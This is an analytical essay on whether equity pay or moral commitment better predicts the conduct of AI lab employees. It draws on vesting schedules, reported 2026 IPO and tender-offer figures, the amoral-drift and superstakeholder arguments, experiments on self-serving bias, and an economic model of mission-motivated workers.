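# Whether financial incentives or moral commitments better predict the conduct of staff at AI labs

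## How AI lab staff are paid, what the labs promise, and what counts as evidence

AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general AI models. They pay their researchers and engineers very well, much of it in equity, meaning a share in a company's ownership. Many of these employees say they took the job because AI could do enormous harm and they wanted to help it go well. OpenAI and Anthropic also have official purposes that include benefiting humanity.

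An employee who cares mostly about money and one who cares mostly about the lab's purpose can work together for years and act the same way. To tell which motive better predicts what staff do, we need to know how and when they are paid, what the labs have promised, and which events would lead the two kinds of employee to act differently.

### From job offer to sale of shares

Suppose a lab that has not yet gone public offers an engineer, Ruth, a salary of $350,000 and 40,000 shares. Investors recently paid $25 a share, so on paper the grant is worth $1 million. The shares follow a vesting schedule, which sets when promised equity becomes the employee's own. Ruth's schedule, a common one at technology companies, gives her a quarter of the shares after one year and the rest in equal monthly portions over the next three years, so she would get none if she left after eleven months.

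Some staff get options instead, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed on the day of the grant. An option to buy at $25 is worth little if the share price stays at $25, but a lot if the price rises tenfold. This is why people who joined a successful lab early can be much richer than people who joined two years later to do the same job.

After eighteen months, Ruth owns 15,000 shares but has no way to sell them. The lab then arranges a tender offer, in which staff of a private company can sell shares to investors. The price is $50 a share, and each person may sell up to a fifth of their vested shares. Ruth sells 3,000 shares for $150,000 before tax.

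At the two-year mark she begins to doubt the lab. If she resigns that day, she keeps her 17,000 vested shares and loses the 20,000 unvested ones, which are worth $1 million at $50 each. The lab goes public a year later at $80 a share, which makes her 27,000 vested shares worth $2.16 million. But she can't sell them for 180 days because of a lock-up, a period after a stock market listing when insiders may not sell their shares. By the time it ends, the price has dropped to $60 and another 5,000 shares have vested. She sells all 32,000 for $1.92 million.

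People often run together two incentives in this story. Unvested shares give Ruth a reason to stay. Vested shares that she has not sold give her a reason to care about the share price, and that reason survives her resignation: someone who quit last month and is waiting for the lock-up to end has as much riding on the price as a colleague who stayed and holds the same number of shares. Once she has sold, only the 5,000 shares still to vest are left, and resigning costs her $300,000. So "she is worth millions" is a poor guide to what a person acting on money would do next. One needs to know how much has vested, how much she has sold, and when the next date falls. (Employers can also push the cost of leaving back up with new grants.)

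### What the labs pay

Anthropic's pay figures are the most detailed, because a company must disclose its finances before it lists its shares. In August 2026 it advertised base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, according to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). Salary is the smaller part of total pay. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) calculates from the company's prospectus that pay costs in the third quarter of 2026 averaged $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.28 million a year. The average includes sales and office staff, and it counts stock awards at their accounting cost, which can be far below what they later sell for.

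Public evidence on the other labs is patchier. Kabir puts total yearly pay for sought-after AI specialists at companies such as Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic in the seven-figure range. Google DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, which is publicly traded, so DeepMind's staff can sell vested stock without a tender offer. Alphabet also earns money from search, advertising and much else, so a setback in AI research affects their wealth less than it would if they worked at a company that works only on AI.

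Anthropic's listing turned paper wealth into something close to cash. On November 18, 2026, Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering (IPO) at $83 a share for 980 million shares, or $81.3 billion of stock. The banks running the sale then bought another 147 million shares, bringing the total to 1,127 million, as Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) puts the company's value at the IPO price at about $1.5 trillion on a "fully diluted" basis, which also counts shares that will be created if staff use their options and their other awards vest. Counting only the roughly 13.4 billion shares in existence after the sale, the value was about $1.1 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, closed that day at $97.17, and were down to $87.64 by November 23.

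Anthropic employees held around 1.8 billion options at an average exercise price of $2.91, plus more than 1.1 billion other share awards, according to company filings cited in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). At a market price of $83, each option is worth about $80 on average. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) gives a reported total of $232 billion for roughly 5,300 employees, or about $44 million each. This is consistent with the average of over $40 million given in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026).

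The average overstates what a typical employee has, though, because early hires hold so much more. Estimates of the number of early employees with $100 million or more range from at least 400 (Fore) to 600 (the research firm Hill.com, cited in Cameron). Hill.com also estimated that up to 2,800 employees, about half the workforce, have more than $10 million, so the median employee probably has about $10 million. These figures come from outsiders' models, and some of the equity may belong to former employees. Still, $10 million equals many years of a very high salary.

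Most holders face a lock-up of up to 180 days, which could end sooner, after the company reports its results for the first quarter of 2027. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) sets out the timetable in the prospectus, which let non-founder directors, officers, consultants, and current and former employees sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading, worth about $26 billion at the offer price. Nobody outside the company knows how much of that they sold. Further batches, which include other investors' shares, are released on December 15 and at intervals through the winter, and a much larger one follows the annual results. Staff may still have to wait to sell after their shares are released. The law firm Cooley's *shares eligible for future sale*, a model text for prospectuses, lists a federal rule on the resale of unregistered shares and the company's own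 insider trading policy as further limits. In early December 2026, then, a typical Anthropic employee is in roughly the same position as Ruth on the day her lab listed, rich on paper and with some cash, but with most of the money still depending on the next few months.

OpenAI's staff are at an earlier stage. The company filed confidential listing papers with the US securities regulator in June 2026 and said it had not decided on timing (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026 and did not commit to 2027. He told *Fortune* that, given the concern over AI safety, this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

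OpenAI's employees have had other ways to sell their shares. The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), describes a tender offer, completed by August 2026, in which OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff at a company valuation of $852 billion. Earlier rounds came to $6.6 billion in October 2025 and $1.5 billion in 2024. The report also quotes the head of Caplight, a firm that tracks private share sales, as saying that such pressure builds because OpenAI employees have held fully vested stock for some time. Those employees have largely lost the incentive to stay until the next vesting date, unless newer grants have replaced it, but they still have an incentive to care about the company's value.

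### What the labs promise

OpenAI's stated mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence means, roughly, AI that can do most of the valuable work people do. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, gives the company's official purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

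OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI became one in 2025, under the control of a nonprofit. Anthropic says its board must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the best interests of the people the company's conduct materially affects, and its public purpose. The list doesn't include weights, so a board could claim to have struck the balance whether it gave up a tenth of its revenue for safety or a thousandth. The legal form lets directors put the purpose ahead of profit in a given decision, but it gives outsiders very little help in predicting whether they will. Google DeepMind is part of an ordinary for-profit company and has no equivalent form of its own.

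A company's official purpose is modestly useful for studying conduct because it is a standard the company chose for itself, which staff can cite when they complain or resign. Without a stated purpose, it is much harder to say whether someone acted on the company's purpose or against it.

### Staff, founders and the company

"The people at Anthropic" or "the people at OpenAI" can mean three different things, and people often argue about one but draw a conclusion about another.

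Rank-and-file staff have salaries and vesting dates but little formal power. At Anthropic, they receive a special class of share that lets them vote on only a few matters and gives them no claim on profits. They can accept or decline a job, raise objections, refuse a project or leave.

Founders are in a different position from other staff. Anthropic's seven co-founders control a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, though a trust whose members have no financial stake elects the majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets this to mean that the founders will largely stay in charge until they leave, since they and the employees can together overrule the trust. The founders' lock-up lasts up to 365 days, and they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. To someone with billions, another billion probably matters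 less than control of the company or a place in history, so a theory of how money affects an engineer with a mortgage may not apply to founders.

An AI lab has to pay for computing power, keep customers and raise capital, whatever its employees' motives. Of the 980 million shares in Anthropic's offering, existing holders sold only 23.6 million; the company issued the rest to raise money for itself. The listing is therefore evidence of what a frontier lab needs to keep operating, but only weak evidence of how greedy its engineers are. Altman's decision to wait may reflect principle or a poor market (share prices had been choppy since the spring), but OpenAI's leadership made that decision, so it is almost no evidence of what motivates researchers lower in the company.

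### Telling the two motives apart

The conduct worth trying to predict is which lab a person joins, what work they choose or refuse there, whether they speak up, and whether they stay or leave. Outsiders can see from public profiles when someone joins or leaves a lab, but a refusal to work on a project usually stays private, as does most dissent. Conclusions about lab staff will therefore rely more on the visible kinds of conduct, which are not necessarily the ones that matter most for safety.

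The useful events are diagnostic cases, in which money and moral commitment predict different conduct, so that what people did tells the two apart. A likelihood ratio makes this exact:

> likelihood ratio = (probability of the conduct if money governs) ÷ (probability of the conduct if moral commitment governs)

Nearly everyone has both motives to some degree, so a motive "governs" here if the person follows it when the two conflict. The ratio is the probability of the conduct if money governs, divided by its probability if moral commitment governs. A ratio near 1 means the conduct is about equally likely either way, so observing it should hardly change anyone's mind. A ratio far above 1 favours money, and one far below 1 favours moral commitment. Multiplying the starting odds that money governs by the ratio gives the updated odds.

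Suppose Ruth, again with invented numbers, stays through a year in which the share price doubles and her lab expands its safety team. A person governed by money would stay with probability 0.95. A person governed by moral commitment would stay with probability 0.90, because the lab seems to be doing what she came for. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so an observer who began at fifty-fifty ends at 51% for money. The observer has learned almost nothing about Ruth's motives from her staying, however warmly she talks about the mission.

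Now suppose that at her two-year mark the lab abandons a safety promise it made in public, and Ruth resigns in protest, giving up $1 million in unvested shares. Assume the probability that she does this is 0.02 if money governs her conduct, since some people leave for a better offer and describe it as a protest. If moral commitment governs, assume it is only 0.20, since many committed people would decide that they can do more good by staying to argue. The ratio is 0.1, which moves the same observer from fifty-fifty to 91% for moral commitment.

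If Ruth had stayed after the broken promise, the ratio would have been 0.98 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2, which would move the observer only to 55% for money. So staying is weak evidence about a person, even in a crisis where a costly resignation could be strong evidence. Critics who conclude that every employee who stays does so for the money are inferring far more than a ratio of 1.2 supports.

Real events are often weaker evidence of motive than they first appear. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic was planning a tender offer at a valuation of at least $350 billion. Staff ended up selling less than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had reportedly wanted to buy. They may have held on out of faith in the mission or, as 金融界 more simply suggests, some may have expected a better price after the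 listing. By November the company's value was roughly four times higher. Both a believer in the mission and a shrewd investor would have kept their shares.

Anthropic has reportedly asked job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. A candidate who cares only about money, and who may have paid for interview coaching, knows which answer to give, so the approved answer has a ratio close to 1. An awkward answer is more informative. Fore quotes a candidate who admitted to the interviewer that they would not be happy about it. Even that is better evidence of honesty than of greed, since a person can mind losing a fortune and still think the company was right to give up its ambitions.

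The method requires probabilities that nobody has measured for lab staff, so a person who already knows what happened can choose numbers that support the explanation they prefer. The ratio also compares only two explanations. If an act is improbable under both, the more likely cause may be something else, such as exhaustion or dislike of a manager.

### The people who did nothing

Arguments about AI labs often rely on famous cases, such as a researcher who gave up a fortune or one who changed employers for more money. These cases mislead unless we also know how many people faced the same choice and acted without attracting attention.

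The same invented probabilities can be applied to a lab with 1,000 staff, of whom 900 are governed by money and 100 by moral commitment. If the lab breaks its promise, 18 of the 900 (2%) resign in apparent protest, as do 20 of the 100 (20%). Reporters then find 38 people who gave up equity and said they did so for reasons of conscience. An observer who started at fifty-fifty about each of them would now be 91% sure that each was sincere. In fact only 20 of the 38 (53%) were, because the starting odds at this lab were nine to one against. Generalising from the 38 to the whole workforce would be a worse mistake, since only 10% of all staff were governed by moral commitment. It would also be wrong to conclude that everyone who stayed was governed by money, because 80 of the 962 were governed by moral commitment.

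The interpretation of resignations depends on the total number of staff. With these probabilities, 38 resignations out of 1,000 staff fit a workforce in which 10% put moral commitment first. If the lab had only 200 staff, the same 38 resignations, with the same interviews and headlines, would fit a workforce in which 94% did.

This is one form of selection effect, a pattern produced by who joins, stays or gets noticed rather than by what the job does to people. It works in both directions. Kabir mentions a researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and who left after a year. The story spread because the sum was so large. It doesn't show that large offers fail to keep people, since researchers who accepted ordinary offers and stayed don't make the news. The reported size of the package also doesn't show how much of it had vested, and so how much money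 the researcher gave up by leaving.

In September 2026 a researcher resigned publicly from Anthropic and accused both that company and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of that month, but the relevant comparison is with the number who shared the researcher's worries, had a comparable amount to lose, and stayed. Some employees had joined only weeks before. Others sell software or protect the network, and may never have had to decide whether to help train a more dangerous model. Others may agree with the company's course on the merits, in which case staying did not go against their conscience. Neither the company nor its critics have published the relevant number, and getting it would take a confidential survey.

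## The case that money predicts conduct

People who think money is the better predictor argue that large financial stakes change how people behave, even those who are not unusually greedy and those who mean what they say about the mission. If this is right, an outsider who knew only an engineer's vesting schedule would predict the engineer's behaviour better than one who knew only the engineer's views on AI risk.

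Money could affect conduct in two ways. People may knowingly choose the option that pays, perhaps with regret. An engineer might admit to a friend that the lab is moving too fast, and stay anyway. Owning a stake may also lead people to believe that the profitable course is right while sincerely thinking they have judged it fairly, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. An engineer reasoning this way would see nothing wrong with the pace.

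### Why a decent shareholder sells to a polluter

The theory behind the first route was originally about shareholders. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, observe that most shareholders care about more than money, and ask why public companies would still tend to behave as if shareholders didn't. They answer that people give weight to the harm an action does only if they feel responsible for it.

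In their example, a company can make $100 cleanly, or $150 while causing pollution that costs other people $60. Each shareholder gives that damage a weight, λ, between 0 (ignores it) and 1 (counts it in full). A shareholder who is asked to vote prefers the clean option if

> 100 > 150 − 60λ

which holds for any λ above 5/6. If most shareholders care that much, the company stays clean and is worth $100.

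Suppose that a bidder who cares only about profit offers $120 for the company and announces that, once in control, he will force out anyone who didn't sell, at a price equivalent to $110. Consider an investor with a thousandth of the shares. If the bid fails, she still gains by having sold, because the bidder pays her at the $120 rate and she can buy her shares back at the $100 rate. If it succeeds, she is paid at the $120 rate instead of the $110 rate. Her own decision will almost certainly not determine the outcome, so she barely feels responsible for it and ignores the pollution when deciding. The other shareholders reason the same way, so the bidder wins and the company pollutes, although most of its owners would have voted against that. A board that expects this may choose to pollute first to keep its job. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift", meaning that market pressure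 leads companies to abandon their social commitments over time.

The drift happens because the investor's gain from selling is certain and entirely hers, while her responsibility is tiny. Hart and Zingales cite some evidence that people try to avoid responsibility. In one field experiment, between 10% and 25% of households did not answer the door when warned that the visitor might be a fund-raiser.

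The theory has limits, some of which Hart and Zingales point out. They think the drift may be weaker than it once was, because American takeover law now largely prevents two-price bids of this kind. They expect it to persist mainly because boards and fund managers wrongly believe they have a legal duty to maximise value. Their later paper, *The New Corporate Governance*, describes shareholders pressing companies to take social and environmental action that may lower the share price.

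The result also depends on how shareholders think about ethics, as ProMarket explains in a summary of the theory. The investor in the example considers only the consequences of her own act. A Kantian, who acts only on rules that everyone could adopt, would ask what would happen if all the owners sold, and might refuse to sell. An AI researcher who says someone else would take her job if she left is reasoning like the investor.

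### From shareholders to "superstakeholders"

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) extends this theory to OpenAI and Anthropic. It argues that both companies protected their missions against the wrong people. The argument has six premises:

1. The founders saw profit-seeking shareholders as the main threat to the mission, so they shielded their boards from them. OpenAI did this through a controlling nonprofit, and Anthropic through a trust that elects most of its directors.
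2. A young company can't afford to pay scarce specialists, or suppliers of computing power, entirely in cash. It pays them partly in equity.
3. Equity gives its holders a shareholder's appetite for profit and risk. Someone who receives only a salary wants a stable employer, but someone with shares can gain a lot from a gamble that succeeds.
4. Most workers have a reason to resist the single-minded pursuit of profit, which can bring lower wages and layoffs. Skilled AI developers have little to fear from either.
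5. Staff and suppliers can cripple the company by withdrawing what they provide, which an ordinary shareholder can't do.
6. The companies' safeguards restrain shareholders and leave these other groups free.

The chapter concludes that key employees and suppliers have become "superstakeholders", who will push the labs towards profit whatever their charters require. Its main example is November 2023, when OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board dismissed Altman, and the board backed down. The chapter admits that it "can only speculate" about what happened inside the company.

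The second and fifth premises are strong. The equity is large. A share sale in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. (This is an increase of 176%, not the nearly 300% stated in the chapter.) And a lab that lost most of its researchers in a week would be in serious trouble.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which has little support. The chapter states that researchers have widely studied how equity turns employees into "profit-focused capitalists", and cites as examples a 2013 article on pensions and the rise of shareholder primacy and a 1990 study of employee stock ownership plans and shareholder wealth. Neither is closely related to whether equity makes a researcher less cautious about a dangerous technology.

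The premise doesn't follow from Hart and Zingales's model either. The condition for a clean vote, 100 > 150 − 60λ, has no term for the number of shares a person owns. Hart and Zingales assume that people feel responsible for harm in proportion to their holding, so doubling someone's shares doubles both the money and the guilt, and the vote stays the same. An engineer can be a superstakeholder only if their sense of responsibility comes from something else, such as having helped to build the system. More equity would then increase the financial incentive without increasing the guilt. That seems psychologically plausible to me, but it is an extra assumption, and the chapter contains no argument for it.

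The fourth premise supports the opposite conclusion about equally well. An engineer who could find another job within weeks can afford to leave on principle. If she wants only money, she may earn more by taking a rival's offer than by trying to make her current employer more profitable.

Events have also weakened the sixth premise. The chapter describes private companies in which ordinary shareholders pose almost no threat. Anthropic now has public shareholders, and once its staff can sell freely, many of them will stop being superstakeholders and become employees with large savings. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard worry about the reverse problem. In a paper whose abstract appears on LexBlog, they warn that OpenAI and Anthropic let "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much of the investors' profit to sacrifice. If those guardians are as powerful as Fried and Reiter fear, staff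 who want profit face a counterweight.

Even a clear drift towards profit at OpenAI need not reflect what its engineers want. According to the chapter, the founders added for-profit elements because they could not compete without far more capital.

### What a $5 million stake does to one person's choices

Each employee decides alone whether to object, vote, sign or resign, although the superstakeholder argument is about employees as a group. In an invented example, an engineer named Daniel holds $5 million of shares in a lab worth $1 trillion, and $2 million of those shares have not vested.

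| What Daniel does | Assumption | Expected cost to him |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a criticism anonymously | It cuts the lab's value by 0.01% ($100 million) | $500 |
| Votes for a safety policy | The policy would cut the lab's value by 10%, and his vote has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the matter | $500 |
| Publishes the criticism under his own name | The same fall in value, plus a 5% chance that the lab dismisses him | $100,500 |
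| Resigns | He loses all his unvested shares | $2,000,000 |

Resigning costs Daniel 4,000 times as much as the anonymous criticism. The ratio would be even larger for Google DeepMind's staff, who hold shares in Alphabet, a much broader company. So if narrow self-interest governs conduct, it should mainly affect whether people stay and whether they keep quiet when speaking could get them fired. It should affect their votes and opinions much less.

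However, a low expected cost alone does not free Daniel's vote from self-interest, because the 1 in 1,000 chance that shrinks his expected financial loss to $500 also shrinks the good he can expect to do. He may also get something from the vote regardless of the result, such as the satisfaction of having been honest or the respect of his colleagues. If that is worth more than $500 to him, he votes for the safety policy. Most people with $5 million would probably pay $500 to avoid endorsing something they thought was wrong.

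Resignation is the reverse case. Daniel certainly loses the $2 million, but his departure may hardly change what the lab does. Like the investor who sells to the polluter, he is certain to gain by staying and shares the responsibility with thousands of others. The first route therefore predicts that staff will support caution when asked their opinion but stay at the lab regardless. Surveys in which employees express worry about AI would not count against it.

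This weakens one part of the superstakeholder argument. If arguing for a faster product launch raises the value of Daniel's shares by $500, the shares give him almost no reason to argue for it. Employees face the same collective action problem as small shareholders. Equity could still make them push for profit if they acted together, or if owning it changed their view of what the company ought to do.

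### When a stake changes what people believe

The best-known experiments on the second route concern a traffic accident. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes the design that Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer used in 1995. A motorcyclist is suing a driver for $100,000. Two participants, one for each side, read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case. They guess what a judge who read the same pages awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, and then have 30 minutes to negotiate a settlement. Both pay more in legal fees the longer they take. If they fail to agree, the judge's award of $30,560 applies.

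Some participants learned which side they were on before they read the testimony, and others learned afterwards. Everyone had the same facts and the same incentives in the negotiation, so a difference between the groups would suggest that knowing their side had changed how people read the evidence. Pairs who knew their roles first were more likely to end without a settlement. Across this series of experiments, plaintiffs' guesses of the award averaged almost twice the defendants'.

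A follow-up, *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), tested whether people could correct the bias. In it, 98 MBA students negotiated the case in 49 pairs for points towards their course grade. Before negotiating, students in 23 of the pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case. In this small sample, one of those pairs (4%) failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26 (35%). The average gap between the two sides' guesses was $4,676 with the exercise and $21,783 without it.

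In the team's earlier work, telling participants about the bias had not helped. They expected to find it in their opponent and thought they were immune themselves. AI researchers who have read a lot about cognitive biases should therefore not assume that their reading protects them. But the success of the exercise counts against the view that financial interest dictates belief, because a short written task removed most of the gap even though the students had as much to gain as before. A lab that regularly requires colleagues to argue against their own plans might get a similar benefit.

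The bias also appears outside the laboratory. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which found that judgements of fairness were self-serving and that this bias was linked to strikes. Autor notes, though, that the study was not an experiment and that negotiators may have given self-serving answers for strategic reasons.

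Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants again settled less often when they knew their roles first, but the effect was substantially smaller. In a Bayesian analysis, the assumption of no effect explained the new data better than the original effect did. Hippel and Hoeppner still judged the replication successful, partly because the way participants weighed the legal arguments fully accounted for the drop in settlements, but that verdict seems generous. The original results probably overstate how often this bias makes negotiations fail. The evidence that people favour arguments for their own side is somewhat stronger.

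It is also unclear whether the participants believed what they reported. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) raises the general problem that when people have a stake in the answer, their reports may be a rational response to the study's incentives rather than a sincere belief. In the accident experiment, this could make a bias harder to find, because a plaintiff who treated the $1 bonus as insurance against a bad ruling would guess low, which would narrow the gap between the sides. It is harder to rule out that participants made self-serving guesses out of habit. *Self-Serving Bias and Self-Deception* discusses findings that people make more self-serving statements when they are mentally overloaded and less able to manage the impression they make, which could mean that the statements are either sincere or automatic.

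### Doctors and drug companies

Research on doctors covers real professional decisions and far larger samples. *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar, Tseng and colleagues, 2016) matched American records of drug company payments from August to December 2013 with doctors' prescriptions. The study examined four heavily prescribed brand-name drugs, each with alternatives in the same class. TCTMD's *When Industry Pays for Meals, Physicians Are More Likely to Prescribe Certain Brand-name Drugs* reports that the study covered 279,669 physicians, although 2 Minute Medicine's *Pharmaceutical industry sponsored meals linked to increased prescribing of promoted medications* (2016) gives 155,849 as the number in the analysis.

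Doctors who had accepted a single meal promoting one of four drugs prescribed that drug more often. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Doctors who accept industry lunches prescribe more promoted drugs* reports odds ratios of 1.18 for the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin, 1.52 and 1.70 for two blood pressure drugs, and 2.18 for the antidepressant desvenlafaxine. For a doctor who would otherwise prescribe a drug to 10% of patients, an odds ratio of 1.18 means prescribing it to just under 12%, and one of 2.18 means almost 20%. The odds ratios account for the doctor's specialty, location, prescribing volume and several other characteristics.

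DeJong and colleagues caution that they found an association, not cause and effect. Sales representatives have good reason to buy lunch for doctors who already like their product. *Influence of pharmaceutical marketing on Medicare prescriptions in the District of Columbia* acknowledges that this could also explain its own results, but calls it more likely that gifts increase prescribing.

*Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin* compared 102,590 doctors, matched so that those who received payments in 2016 resembled those who did not. In 2017 the paid doctors had 57.8 more insulin claims on average. But their claims had risen since 2016 by an average of only 2.4 more than the other group's, so most of the difference already existed in 2016. Some of that earlier difference may have come from meals and fees in 2016 or before, so 2.4 could underestimate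 the total effect of payments. Still, citing 57.8 as the effect of a payment probably exaggerates it a great deal.

The review *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically* describes a case closer to the second route. After doctors attended a company's symposium with all expenses paid, their prescribing of two of its drugs tripled, yet they insisted the trip had not influenced them. However, the same review found no significant link between attending industry-paid lunches and asking a hospital to stock the company's drug.

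These studies are also an imperfect guide to the effects of equity because a doctor who accepts a sandwich gets no commission on the prescriptions that follow. If the meal changes what the doctor prescribes, the cause may be gratitude or a persuasive sales pitch over lunch. AI lab staff hear their employer's point of view every day and usually like their colleagues, so similar influences could affect them even if they owned no shares. The research on doctors supports the claim that people can be swayed without noticing, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a large financial stake.

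### Does the evidence apply to AI labs?

The main objection to the second route is that nearly all of its evidence comes from other settings. MBA students argued over a stranger's traffic accident for points towards a grade, and doctors chose between similar pills. AI researchers have much more at stake, and they may have spent years thinking about the risks before they owned any shares. They also share the danger, since an engineer's stock is worthless to her if the technology kills her. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) also reports that wanting something to be true does not always distort a person's judgement.

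Defenders of the money view can reply that expertise does little to protect against self-serving bias. Babcock and colleagues point to earlier research suggesting that experienced trial lawyers and professional negotiators may have the same bias. Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 students at twelve American law schools, start from earlier findings that lawyers and law students tend to be overconfident and self-serving when representing a client. The questions at AI labs also leave more room for bias than the accident case did. Participants in that experiment knew that a judge had already chosen a figure, and they earned a bonus for getting close to it. A researcher deciding whether the next model is safe enough to train may not find out for years whether she was right.

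Daniel's position suggests a stronger reply that combines the two routes. His opinion has almost no effect on his wealth through the share price, or on whether AI turns out well. But if he wants to keep the $2 million and also thinks the lab is reckless, he has to live with that conflict every working day. He could end it without giving up any money by deciding that the lab is responsible after all. His opinion would then follow from his decision to stay, so self-interest could shape it even though it barely affects the share price. The danger he shares with everyone else would give him little reason to judge the lab accurately, because his private optimism barely changes that danger.

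The most persuasive form of the case for money, that a financial stake changes what employees believe, is still a conjecture about AI labs. Simply comparing employees with outsiders couldn't confirm it, because people who think the risks are small may be more willing to join. A better test would use differences in pay that have little to do with anyone's opinions. Two engineers hired for the same job a month apart, just before and just after a jump in the share price, can hold options of very different value. If a stake changes beliefs, the engineer with the more valuable options should become less worried about the lab's conduct than the other over the following years, and this difference in worry should shrink after both have sold. The labs have the pay records such a study would need and could pair them with a confidential survey.

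## The case that moral commitment predicts conduct

The case for moral commitment is that an engineer's beliefs before she joins a lab predict her conduct better than her vesting schedule does. It starts with the choice of employer, whereas the case for money starts later, once people own shares. Someone who believes that AI could be catastrophic, and that a careful lab would make this less likely, has a reason to join such a lab that other applicants lack. If enough people choose this way, a lab with a serious purpose ends up with staff who share it. On this view, they would work hard without large bonuses, object when the lab departs from its purpose, and leave if objecting fails.

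### A model of workers who care about the result

Besley and Ghatak (2004), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, turned this idea into an economic model, which they published in a journal the following year. An employer hires a worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The employer can't observe effort, so the contract consists of a fixed wage, w, and a bonus, b, for success. Effort, e, is the probability of success, and it costs the worker e²/2. Success is worth π to the employer. If the worker shares the employer's mission, success also gives her a personal benefit, θ. Her expected payoff is

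> w + e(b + θ) − e²/2

which is largest when e = b + θ. A dollar of bonus and a dollar's worth of caring therefore produce the same effort. The employer, who expects to earn e(π − b) − w, does best by setting

> b = (π − θ)/2

or by paying no bonus at all if the worker values success more than the employer does. This holds when the worker has poor alternatives. If she could get a payoff of u elsewhere, and u is high enough to matter, the employer has to match it:

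> b = √(2(u − w)) − θ

Suppose success is worth $600,000, the fixed wage is $50,000, and the formulas are in millions of dollars. Paul cares only about money. Ines gets satisfaction worth $200,000 if the project succeeds. In the last two rows of the table, profit-seeking employers have bid against each other for staff until they make no profit.

| Worker and market | Bonus for success | Chance of success | Expected pay |
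|---|---|---|---|
| Paul, poor alternatives | $300,000 | 30% | $140,000 |
| Ines, poor alternatives | $200,000 | 40% | $130,000 |
| Paul, employers competing | $500,000 | 50% | $300,000 |
| Ines, employers competing | $300,000 | 50% | $200,000 |

When both have poor alternatives, Ines earns less than Paul and succeeds more often. When employers compete, her bonus is $200,000 lower than his, exactly the value she places on the mission.

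Besley and Ghatak also show that workers end up with employers who share their mission. A well-matched worker and employer produce more than a mismatched pair, so they can always find a contract they both prefer. Besley and Ghatak give hospitals as a real example, since for-profit hospitals rely more on performance bonuses for their managers than non-profit ones do.

The model assumes that employers can see who is motivated, but no recruiter can. Low pay would partly solve this, because Paul would turn down Ines's contract for the $500,000 bonus elsewhere. A lab that matches the best offers in the industry can't screen applicants this way, so it has to rely on interviews, in which Paul can imitate Ines.

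### What happens when the employer changes course

Suppose Ines has accepted the $300,000 bonus and her employer then abandons the mission. Her θ drops to zero, and her chance of success falls from 50% to 30%. After subtracting the cost of her effort, her payoff is $95,000, compared with $175,000 at a profit-seeking employer. She will leave unless her employer raises her bonus to $500,000, while Paul has no reason to respond. Because the model predicts different conduct from the two, this case is useful for the likelihood ratio. Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is at least the sort of act the model predicts from someone who has lost faith in an employer.

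But the workers in the model have no wealth and nothing to forfeit. If Ines also had the $2 million of unvested shares that Daniel had in the earlier example, an $80,000 gain from leaving would be far smaller than the loss. She would stay and put in less effort. So vesting could replace protest with disengagement, which outsiders almost never see.

Committed staff may also influence an employer without threatening to leave. Besley and Ghatak extend the model by placing missions on a scale from 0 to 1. In this example, 0 means building AI as fast as possible and 1 means proceeding very cautiously. The employer's ideal is 0.2 and Ines's is 0.8, and each values success less the further the mission is from their ideal. If the employer imposes 0.2, success is worth $20,000 to Ines. If her alternatives are poor, she needs a bonus of $290,000 and succeeds 31% of the time. At the midpoint, 0.5, success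 is worth $155,000 to her and $555,000 to the employer. Her bonus falls to $200,000, her chance of success rises to 35.5%, and the employer is better off too.

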